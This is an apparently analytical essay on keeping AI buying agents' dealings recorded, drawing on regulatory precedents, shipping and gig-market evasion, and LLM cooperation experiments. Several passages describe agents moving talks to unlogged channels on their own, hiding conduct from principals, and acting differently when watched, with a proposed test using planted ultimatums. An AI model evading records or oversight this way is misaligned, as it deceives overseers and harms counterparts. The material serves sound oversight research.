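American finance has a precedent for punishing off-record dealing. Broker-dealers must keep copies of their business communications for at least three years, but many employees texted colleagues and clients from personal phones, and their firms kept no copies. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, began a campaign against this in December 2021. It had charged more than 100 firms and collected more than $2 billion in penalties by late 2024, or very roughly $20 million a firm, according to its own count, quoted in BCLP's *SEC Off-Channel Communications Enforcement Sweep Continues*.

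In August 2024 the SEC penalized 26 firms a total of more than $390 million over off-channel communications, with individual penalties ranging from $400,000 to $50 million, according to BCLP's *SEC Enforcement Sweep Regarding Off-Channel Communications Net 26 More Settlements*. Three firms that reported themselves paid between $1.6 million and $5.5 million. Akin's *SEC Fines 16 Firms More Than $81 Million for Off-Channel Communications* reports that employees at several levels of authority took part at those 16 firms, and that the missing messages probably deprived the SEC of evidence in other investigations.

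The penalties show that a determined regulator can make off-record dealing expensive, but not how much of it stopped. Enforcement can also fade. White & Case's *SEC Announces Possible Last Wave of Off-Channel Communications Enforcement Actions* suggested that a January 2025 round, in which 12 firms agreed to pay over $63 million, might be the last because the government was changing. *AI Heightens Old Compliance Risks For Investment Advisers* (Edwards, 2026) reports that two investment trade bodies asked the SEC in May 2026 to modernise its record-keeping rule, citing the cases of 2022 to 2025 as evidence that the rule doesn't suit the technology advisers use.

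SEC investigators could also prove that the missing conversations had taken place, because texts often remain on somebody's phone. A regulator of agent markets might lack such evidence, because two agents can use a channel that keeps no record.

### Ships that stop broadcasting

International rules require most large ships to broadcast their identity and position by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). The system is meant to prevent collisions, but satellites also pick up the signals, so outsiders can follow a ship across an ocean. A crew can switch the transmitter off. Maritime guidelines allow this when broadcasting would endanger the ship, for example in waters with pirates.

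In *Hot Spots of Unseen Fishing Vessels*, Welch, Clavelle and colleagues (2022) identified more than 55,000 times between 2017 and 2019 when fishing vessels seemed to have deliberately switched off their tracking transponders. These gaps hid up to 6% of the vessels' activity, or over 4.9 million hours. They were most common near the edges of national fishing waters and near places where fishing vessels transfer their catch to cargo ships. A transfer between two ships with their transponders off closely resembles two AI agents dealing off the record, since both crews may want to hide it. But the researchers also found signs that some crews were hiding from pirates or competitors, so a gap doesn't prove wrongdoing.

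Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues (2024), in *Satellite Mapping Reveals Extensive Industrial Activity at Sea*, compared satellite images with ships' AIS tracking signals. They found that 72% to 76% of industrial fishing vessels did not appear in public tracking data, against 21% to 30% of transport and energy vessels. Many fishing vessels are not required to broadcast, so the gap reflects limits in the rules as well as evasion.

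A ship under way normally broadcasts every few seconds, so its silence is easy to notice. But an agent makes deals irregularly, so a gap in its record could mean either that it was inactive or that it was threatening suppliers by telephone. A protocol could make an agent's silence noticeable too by requiring each firm to sign a daily statement of how many final demands its agents had made on any channel. A firm could lie, but a false signed statement is easier to punish than a missing entry.

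### Whose decision it was

A manufacturer's purchasing manager might tell its buying agent to take sensitive talks to a private channel. Because the agent is following instructions, the manufacturer should face the same consequences as if the manager had moved the talks there personally.

The agent might also leave the record without being told to, for example because training rewarded it for discounts and it had found that suppliers concede more when nobody is keeping a log. There is already evidence that agents can set up channels of their own. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI's agents exchanged messages on an unsanctioned message board during the July 2026 Hugging Face incident. Those agents were working on a test, not bargaining over a deal, so the incident doesn't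 show how often trading agents would use such channels.

An agent that leaves the recorded channel on its own initiative hides its conduct from the other suppliers. It may also hide it from its principal, because the operator trace may not cover the new channel. The manufacturer therefore has its own reasons to prevent this, and can limit which services the agent may contact and compare the agent's orders with the conversations in its trace. These controls do not help when a manager wants the talks off the record.

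Outsiders often won't be able to tell which happened, so the simplest rule would hold the principal responsible either way but reduce the penalty if it reports the problem promptly, as the SEC did for firms that came forward. A written ban alone shouldn't be enough. Mondaq's *Dance Like No One Is Watching* describes a brokerage, Benjamin Edwards, that prohibited employees from texting about business but had no procedure for checking that they complied, and FINRA fined it $750,000.

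### Lower fees and fewer exits

It is difficult to punish counterparts for taking their dealings off the record when nobody knows which side suggested it. Xie and Zhu found that two-thirds of drivers had done at least one private job within 137 days, including some of the app's busiest, so banning them all would have damaged the business. Agents may leave better evidence, because two that have just met through a protocol have to use it to propose dealing elsewhere. Software could log each proposal and who made it. Agents that already know each other's private addresses could make the proposal outside the protocol, where it wouldn't be logged.

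Closing other channels helps a little. Gu (2024) found in *Technology and Disintermediation in Online Marketplaces* that off-platform dealing on an American freelance marketplace fell by about 18% when mainland China blocked Skype. Monitoring helps too, but in the undercover experiment over 40% of sellers were willing to leave the platform even when it could read their messages. That share was up to 21.3 percentage points higher when it could not.

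Whoever runs the record can also charge partners less once they trust each other. In the example, two strangers will pay up to 7 to log their first order, but only up to 1 per order once they trust each other. An operator who charges 7 for the first order and 1 for each later one collects 16 over ten orders, while one who charges 4 every time loses the pair as soon as they trust each other. Enache and Rhodes recommend lowering the fee in this way and cite CoachUp, which matches athletes with coaches. Its commission starts at 43% and falls to 6% once a client has booked five or more sessions. The drawback is that newcomers pay the most.

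If the fee is 2% of each order, partners who put the chance of a breach at 2% will deal off the record, however large the order, because the fee alone cancels the value of the protection. With a flat fee of 4, they would stay on the record for orders of 350 or more. Under a subscription, partners save no fee by taking an order off the record. Lalamove drivers who paid a subscription instead of commission showed no visible rise in private deals.

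If the chance of a breach falls below 1.5%, the two sides will take the order of 200 off the record even when recording is free, since secrecy is still worth 3. Hiding prices and names from readers would then do more to keep the order on the record than cutting the fee. In *Marketplace Leakage*, a model of one-off deals, some buyers and sellers also leave in equilibrium, so a designer should expect some leakage.

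Marketplaces that run a record may be tempted to forbid outside dealing. In the European Union, the Digital Markets Act requires the largest platforms to let sellers offer different prices elsewhere. Keeping the record separate from any marketplace avoids the conflict, because a supplier could deal outside the marketplace without paying its commission and still log the deal.

### Services that only logged deals receive

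Payment companies, insurers and courts could give the two firms more reason to stay on the record. In the example, the trusted pair is better off by 3 if it leaves. If a lender charged two percentage points less to advance money against logged orders, the pair would save 4 on an order of 200, which is enough to make it stay.

In the delivery data, jobs were more likely to go private when the customer chose to pay cash. Xie and Zhu estimate that the app's escrow service is worth about ¥6 a job, only about a third of the average commission. Customers moving furniture rarely went private, perhaps because they wanted the app's help if something broke.

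Insurers could cover only logged deals. The shipping association BIMCO has published a comparable standard contract clause about ships that switch off their AIS tracking. Firms with a legitimate need for secrecy would have to give up either their privacy or their cover. Firms that trust each other enough to go without insurance would hardly be affected.

The strongest step a legislature could take is to make unlogged contracts unenforceable. English law has similarly refused since 1677 to enforce certain promises, such as a guarantee of someone else's debt, without a signed document. For agents, a blanket rule would stop a supplier from suing if the manufacturer pressed it into an unlogged deal and then didn't pay. Only the side that proposed keeping the deal off the record should therefore lose the right to sue, or the larger firm if nobody can tell who proposed it.

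All these services protect against broken promises, so the parties have more reason to log ordinary orders than threats. The services still help indirectly, because if the manufacturer needs a logged order to get insurance or credit, the new price will appear in the record on Monday afternoon, even though the ultimatum behind it came by telephone.

### Suppliers that refuse unlogged deals

A buying agent could not deal off the record if every supplier's software refused, but a few exceptions are enough to make such deals possible. If 95% of suppliers refuse, a buyer that asks 20 of them still has a 64% chance of finding one that agrees. At the rate of agreement in the undercover experiment, a buyer that asks three has an 89% chance.

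A buyer still has to log some deals if the suppliers that accept unlogged orders can't meet all its needs. Suppose it needs 100 units and has 20 equal suppliers that can make 130 in total. If 12 refuse unlogged orders, the other eight can supply only 52, so the buyer must buy at least 48 on the record, though it could still threaten the eight.

Each member of the coalition will be tempted to take the unlogged order itself. Suppose the order would earn it 20, and the coalition expels any member it catches. If membership is worth 2 on each later deal, with d at 0.95 as before, an expelled member loses 38, so the coalition has to catch a little over half of such deals to deter them. If membership is worth only 1 a deal, an expelled member loses 19, and the coalition fails even if it catches every such deal.

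Coalitions should therefore last longest among suppliers that are hard to replace, value what the group offers and can see one another's deliveries. They are least likely to form among suppliers that depend on one buyer, which lose the most by refusing to deal. A joint refusal can also break competition law. A large customer, such as a government department, can avoid the legal problem by requiring logged dealings on its own, and its suppliers may then find it easier to use the same software with everyone.

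### Thin histories

Counterparts can also treat a short record as a warning. If each logged deal improved a firm's terms elsewhere by more than 3, the trusted pair would have reason to keep logging.

A short record can have an innocent explanation, though. Suppose three-quarters of firms with thin histories are simply new or small, and the rest are hiding bad conduct that would make suppliers charge 10 more per deal. A supplier that can't tell them apart will charge all of them 2.5 more. Honest newcomers then pay extra, as they do when names are easy to replace, and the firms hiding bad conduct pay 2.5 more instead of the 10 more they would pay with a full record.

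Suppliers can narrow this down by comparing a firm's record with its size. Six logged orders in a year look normal for a two-person workshop and very odd for a manufacturer with 500 employees. The comparison reveals a firm that keeps most of its dealings off the record, but not one that hides only its threats.

### Matching entries to payments and deliveries

Money and goods leave traces that the two firms can't easily remove. Lalamove's GPS tracks revealed private deliveries, and satellite images revealed silent ships. An auditor could compare the manufacturer's log with its bank payments, delivery notes and tax invoices, and ask about every payment missing from the log. Anyone could do part of this check for payments made on a blockchain.

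The comparison finds unlogged deals much more readily than unlogged threats, because threats don't show up in payments. If the manufacturer logs its new order, the auditor has to notice that the price fell by a fifth with no recorded negotiation. Sales of data or computing involve no physical delivery to track, and partners can pay in ways that are hard to trace, for example by adding the price of a private deal to a later logged one.

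Somebody must also be allowed to see the accounts. Honest firms will bear the cost of the audit and lose privacy too, and small firms will feel the cost most. An auditor could limit both by checking only firms whose logged purchases fall well short of what their published accounts imply. As with ships, a firm should have a chance to explain a mismatch before it is penalized, because it may have cancelled an order, paid a deposit or bought something it was not required to log.

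## Testing whether a scheme works

Bank payments and delivery notes can show that a deal is missing from the record, but they seldom reveal a missing threat. Someone judging a proposal or a pilot can test for this by making threats themselves. If they send 50 ultimatums, they know how many entries there should be and can catch a single omission, which random checks of receipts usually miss.

### Planting an ultimatum

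The test compares two buyers that differ only in how they treat one supplier.

1. Set up two buying firms with the same size, orders and payment history. One will threaten a supplier and the other will stay polite.
2. Collect quotes for both firms from 20 suppliers that have no contact with one another.
3. Have the harsh buyer's agent give one supplier an hour to cut its price by a fifth or lose the account.
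4. Send unconnected agents to look up the buyer after an hour, a day, a week and a month, and note when each one first sees the entry.
5. Ask the other 19 suppliers for new quotes for both buyers. Note which of them looked up the harsh buyer unprompted, and how their terms changed.
6. Repeat the threat in the protocol's standard form, in plain text and by telephone. Then file a false complaint against the polite buyer, and bring the harsh buyer back under a new name.

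The test includes a polite buyer because quotes also change for reasons other than the threat. If the harsh buyer's quotes rise by 12 (in thousands of dollars) and the polite buyer's rise by 2 because steel became more expensive, the threat accounts for 10, which is L, the cost per deal in the restraint condition.

If the victim is an actor who always reports the threat, coverage will look better than it is. Firms that agree in advance to receive test threats, without knowing when, will behave more naturally. The tester should tell them the threat was a test once they have decided whether to report it. The operator should then label the planted entries as tests, since it can't delete them from an append-only log.

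The operator shouldn't know which firms belong to the tester. Chishti and colleagues warn that agents may learn to pass familiar checks without being competent, and recommend generating new checks. An operator could likewise learn to pass a fixed set of test threats, so the tester should vary the wording, deadlines and victims.

A pilot should also run long enough for readers to act on what they learn, because their reactions can stop new evidence from reaching the record. Chard and colleagues simulated agents that lie, and measured detection with the F1 score, which is 1 when a system flags every liar and nobody else. Detection scored 1.00 when agents picked partners at random. It fell to 0.07 when agents refused to deal with anyone whose rating was poor, because the liars received no more requests and so no more bad ratings. Ratings in that system fade within days, so a month-long pilot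 of a similar record could look excellent in the first week but fail by the fourth.

### What to measure

| Measure | How to calculate it | Worrying result | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage (q) | Share of planted threats that reach the record, for each channel | One channel far below the rest | Agents can move their threats there |
| Consultation rate (r) | Share of suppliers that look up the buyer and change their terms | Many look but few react | Suppliers doubt the entries or depend on the buyer |
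| Agreement | Share of readers in different groups that get the same answer about a threatening buyer | Some groups see a clean buyer | Separate registers, old copies or two versions of the log |
| Cost of a false record | Cheapest way to make a bad buyer look good, or a good one look bad | Cheaper than the profit from doing it | Weak identity checks or weak rules on evidence |
| Harm to newcomers | Extra that an honest new buyer pays compared with an established one | Still high after several clean deals | Suppliers treat a short history as a bad one |
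| Information leaked | How often an outsider guesses the complainant or the price, with and without the record | Much better guesses with the record | Victims will stop reporting |

The tester should calculate agreement only for buyers that have made threats. Suppose a record covers 1,000 buyers, 20 of which have threatened somebody, and metal suppliers can see all 20 entries while plastics suppliers see none. Agreement across all buyers would be 98%, even though the two groups disagree about all 20 that made threats.

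Two audiences can also agree on something false, so the tester has to compare the record with what the test buyers did. Popularity is a poor substitute for this comparison. Chard and colleagues had a language model rate 14,966 comments by 5,000 agents on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, and found a correlation of only 0.03 between the ratings and the agents' upvotes.

### Scoring an invented pilot

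Suppose an industry body runs a pilot called BuyerCheck, in which buyers and suppliers file signed receipts and any member can look up a buyer. A tester plants 50 ultimatums, holds 200 courteous negotiations and asks 100 unconnected suppliers for quotes.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Coverage | 35 of 50 threats: 28 of 30 in the standard form, 6 of 10 in plain text, 1 of 10 by telephone |
| Consultation rate | 72 of 100 suppliers looked up the buyer, and 60 charged it more |
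| Agreement | 65 of the 72 saw the threat; the other 7 got an old copy |
| Delay | Entries appeared after two further deals, on average |
| False entries | 10 of the 200 courteous negotiations led to a bad entry |
| Cost of a false good record | Three attempts to return under a new company failed |
| Cost of a false bad record | $300 for a complaint that cost its target $30,000 |
| Harm to newcomers | $2,000 extra on each of the first five deals |
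| Information leaked | An outsider named the complainant for 14 of the 35 entries; guessing would get about 2 |

Coverage is 0.70 and the consultation rate is 0.60, so their product is 0.42. The restraint condition requires 0.53, so BuyerCheck fails. An ultimatum earns 100 but costs only 0.42 × 190, or about 80. Allowing for false entries, which leave an honest buyer with less to lose, lowers the cost to about 74. The delay of two deals lowers it to about 67.

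Automatic lookups would help most. If every supplier's software checked the record before quoting, and five-sixths of those who looked still reacted, the ultimatum would cost about 93. Publishing entries immediately would raise that to about 103, just above the gain. But 50 threats are too few to rely on such a narrow margin, since the true coverage could plausibly be from 56% to 81%. At 56%, an ultimatum would cost only 81 under the improved scheme.

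Those calculations also assume that buyers choose channels in the same proportions as the tester. A buyer that knows the scheme will make its threats by telephone, and only one telephone threat in ten reached the record. With coverage at 0.10, the ultimatum costs the buyer about 8, even after both improvements. BuyerCheck should therefore be judged by its telephone result, unless something else stops the agent from calling.

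The other results would cause harm more slowly. A $300 complaint that costs its target $30,000 invites abuse by rivals, so the operator should require a signed demand or suspend unsupported entries faster. The leak is also serious because if buyers can identify a complainant 40% of the time, fewer victims will report, and coverage would probably fall after the pilot ended. Newcomers pay $10,000 in total, which is modest next to the $50,000 in the earlier example of wary suppliers.

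### When language models learn about their partners

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measure how language models play when they learn about a partner's past. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, used a donation game in which one agent can give up 1 unit of payoff so that another gains 5. They told the agents to be self-interested and far-sighted, and no pair met twice, so a recipient could never donate back to its donor. In one version, only the pair knew what the donor did. In the other, the recipient posted a public message about it in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism.

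Each game had nine agents and 36 rounds, and the researchers ran it five times for each of eight models. In the open-ended version, the agents believed the game would continue indefinitely. The table shows the share of donors that gave.

| Model | No gossip, open-ended | Gossip, open-ended | Gossip, known last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0% | 94% | 0% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% | 96% |
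| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 0% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 54% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 2% |

Gossip has a very large effect, but it mostly disappears when the agents know which round is the last. That fits the theory, because an agent with no future deals gains nothing from a good reputation. In an earlier donor game, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) also gave language models information about one another's behaviour, but Zhu and colleagues point out that the game had a fixed length, so cooperation was not the best choice for a self-interested agent.

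The prompts make it harder to say why gossip worked. With gossip, the donor was told that the recipient's message would be permanent and visible to all future agents. Without gossip, the donor was told that nobody else would see the action. Some of the effect may therefore come from the warning alone, rather than from what partners knew.

Zhu and colleagues also tested false gossip by adding two agents that always defected, praised each other and slandered everyone else. With most models, the honest agents still earned more than the pair did. Cooperation dropped sharply when the researchers replaced the messages with a bare 1 or 0 and didn't say which was good. A similar problem arises in the ERC-8004 registries when reviewers use one tag for several scales.

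Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, found a much weaker effect. They had six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, play four games with one another, among them the prisoner's dilemma and a game in which players contribute to a common fund. They scored payoffs on a scale where 0 is the payoff when everybody defects and 1 is the payoff when everybody cooperates. They repeated each combination of models three times, for more than 50,000 decisions.

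| Arrangement | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| One meeting, no information | 0.07 |
| New partner each round, with the partner's last three rounds shown | 0.32 |
| The same, with the histories of the partner's partners added | 0.23 |
| Same partner every round | 0.59 |
| A mediator that can play for those who choose it | 0.70 |
| Binding contracts with payments between players | 0.80 |

Showing histories was the least effective of the arrangements Tewolde and colleagues tried. Extra history didn't help, though the difference between 0.32 and 0.23 is well within the margin of error. Binding contracts did best, but the experiment enforced them automatically.

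The models punished bad histories reliably, defecting 80% to 100% of the time against a partner that had defected in the last round. They were worse at rewarding good histories, and cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no history. A buyer in such a market would gain little from a clean record and could do better by starting again under a new name.

Several differences might explain why one study found near-universal cooperation and the other found little. Tewolde and colleagues mixed strong and weak models in the same population, whereas Zhu and colleagues report each model separately. Gossip also includes a judgement, whereas someone reading a list of past moves has to work out who was at fault. The expected length of the game is a less convincing explanation. Agents in *CoopEval* expected another round with a probability of 0.8, while the gossip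 study used a discount factor of 0.99. But when Tewolde and colleagues varied that probability in the prisoner's dilemma, records worked better when agents expected a shorter game, the opposite of what theory predicts.

### When agents know they are on record

In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested whether being watched changes agents' behaviour. They told some agents that their choice in a one-round prisoner's dilemma would be recorded for future opponents to see, and told others that it was anonymous. Each agent also saw a score for its partner, from −5 to 5. The study used five small open-weight models, with 1,000 trials for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and 1,000 for ordinary instruction-following models.

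| | Reasoning models | Instruction-following models |
|---|---|---|
| Extra cooperation when on record | 11.6 percentage points | 3.9 percentage points |
| Extra cooperation with high-scoring partners, compared with low-scoring ones | 53.2 percentage points | 37.2 percentage points |

The models responded far more to their partner's reputation than to their own. If larger models behave similarly, a record will change how suppliers treat a buyer much more than it changes how the buyer behaves. But each trial lasted only one round, so the agents never met the future opponents they had been told about and could not learn that a bad score has consequences. When their choices were anonymous, some reasoning models also defected more against partners with the top score than against those just below it, which suggests that a very good reputation can make an agent a target.

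Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, had groups of ten agents contribute to a common fund for ten rounds. After each round, the whole group saw either every member's contribution or only the average. The study covered 108 sessions and 972 language-model agents running on GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. In the statistical baseline, contributions fell by about three percentage points a round when only the average was visible, and showing individual contributions offset that fall almost exactly.

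The improvement didn't last. When Hu and colleagues moved the agents to a final round with strangers and no history, most went back to playing selfishly. GPT-4.1 generally gave less than it expected from others, but gave more when contributions were public and two of the ten players were bots that always gave everything. A tester who watches only the recorded channel may therefore see an agent's best behaviour.

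Agents may also speak differently off the record. *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (2026) compares each agent's public statements in a debate with its private answers at the same point. Under social pressure, agents often publicly moved towards the position of someone with influence over them. In some private answers, they gave a career risk or a funding tie as the reason. A log of a supplier's polite replies to a large customer might mislead later readers in the same way.

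### How far these games are from a negotiation

Most of these games offer two choices with fixed payoffs, while a buying agent can invent an ultimatum, soften it, bluff or hint. Players can't move to a private channel, and none depends on another for most of its income. The records are usually accurate, though Zhu and colleagues allowed lies. Above all, the researchers put the partner's history or the gossip in front of the agent. That fixes the consultation rate at close to 100%, so the results don't show how many suppliers would check a record on their own.

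The instructions also differ from those an agent might get in practice. Zhu and colleagues told their agents to maximise their own long-term payoff, and Tewolde and colleagues told theirs to maximise their own points. A purchasing manager may ask for this quarter's savings, which would shorten the agent's horizon and make a good reputation worth less to it. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may bargain differently.

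Zhu and colleagues include a market where buyers choose products and post messages about sellers, and gossip improved results there too. But sellers can choose only between high and low quality, so the market is a better test of broken promises than of threats.

### The missing experiment on segmentation

In no known study could an agent mistreat one counterpart and stay polite to the rest while the experimenters varied what the rest could see. Some studies control how far information spreads. *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025) adapted an experiment on people in which a player could send an anonymous note about a group member to that member's future partners. In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025), each agent decides whether to gossip and with whom, so agents can end up knowing different things.

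The closest test is Wu and Silva's *Gossip Agents* (2026), which compared agents that kept their opinions of others private, shared them with neighbours or shared them with everybody. How widely agents shared opinions affected cooperation in both games tested. In one, where agents pick apples that stop growing back if the agents pick too many, sharing opinions led to higher rewards and less fighting.

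The agents in that study learned by trial and error and were not language models. Their own reputation counted directly towards their reward, so a bad reputation lowered it even if no other agent treated them differently. A buying agent with a bad reputation loses money only if suppliers change their quotes.

An experiment on segmentation could use one buying agent and 20 supplier agents that negotiate in free text, each over its own channel, for 100 deals. Five suppliers would sell mostly to this buyer, and the other 15 would have alternatives. The researchers would separately vary whether suppliers can look up past dealings and whether the buyer believes they can.

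| | Suppliers can't look up the buyer | Suppliers can look up the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer told that its dealings are private | Ordinary private bargaining | Suppliers' reactions alone |
| Buyer told that suppliers can see its record | Effect of the warning alone | A working shared record |

Suppliers should pay a small fee to look up the buyer, so that the experiment measures how often they consult the record instead of assuming it. Both sides should be able to open an unlogged channel, which would show how many dealings are still recorded when agents can avoid the log. The main outcomes would be the number of ultimatums in each run, which suppliers received them, and what the others charged afterwards. If the buyer threatens mainly the five dependent suppliers and the other 15 go on quoting as before, the experiment has reproduced segmentation. If ultimatums become more common when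 everybody can read about them, the record is helping the buyer intimidate suppliers.

The experiment would need many more runs than the existing studies used. Deals within a run affect one another, so the sample size is the number of runs. If the buyer sends an ultimatum in 30% of private runs and a record halves that rate, an 80% chance of detecting the difference would take about 120 runs in each of the four conditions. Zhu and colleagues ran each setting five times, and Tewolde and colleagues ran each three times.

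Ultimatums may also be rare, because language models have tended to bargain cautiously. If only 5% of private runs contain one, detecting a drop to 2.5% takes about 900 runs per condition. Researchers could make ultimatums more common by rewarding the buyer in training for the discounts it wins, which is also how a principal might end up with an aggressive agent. The results would then apply to agents trained that way, and repeating the runs with a buyer that hasn't had this training would show how much of the problem the training created.
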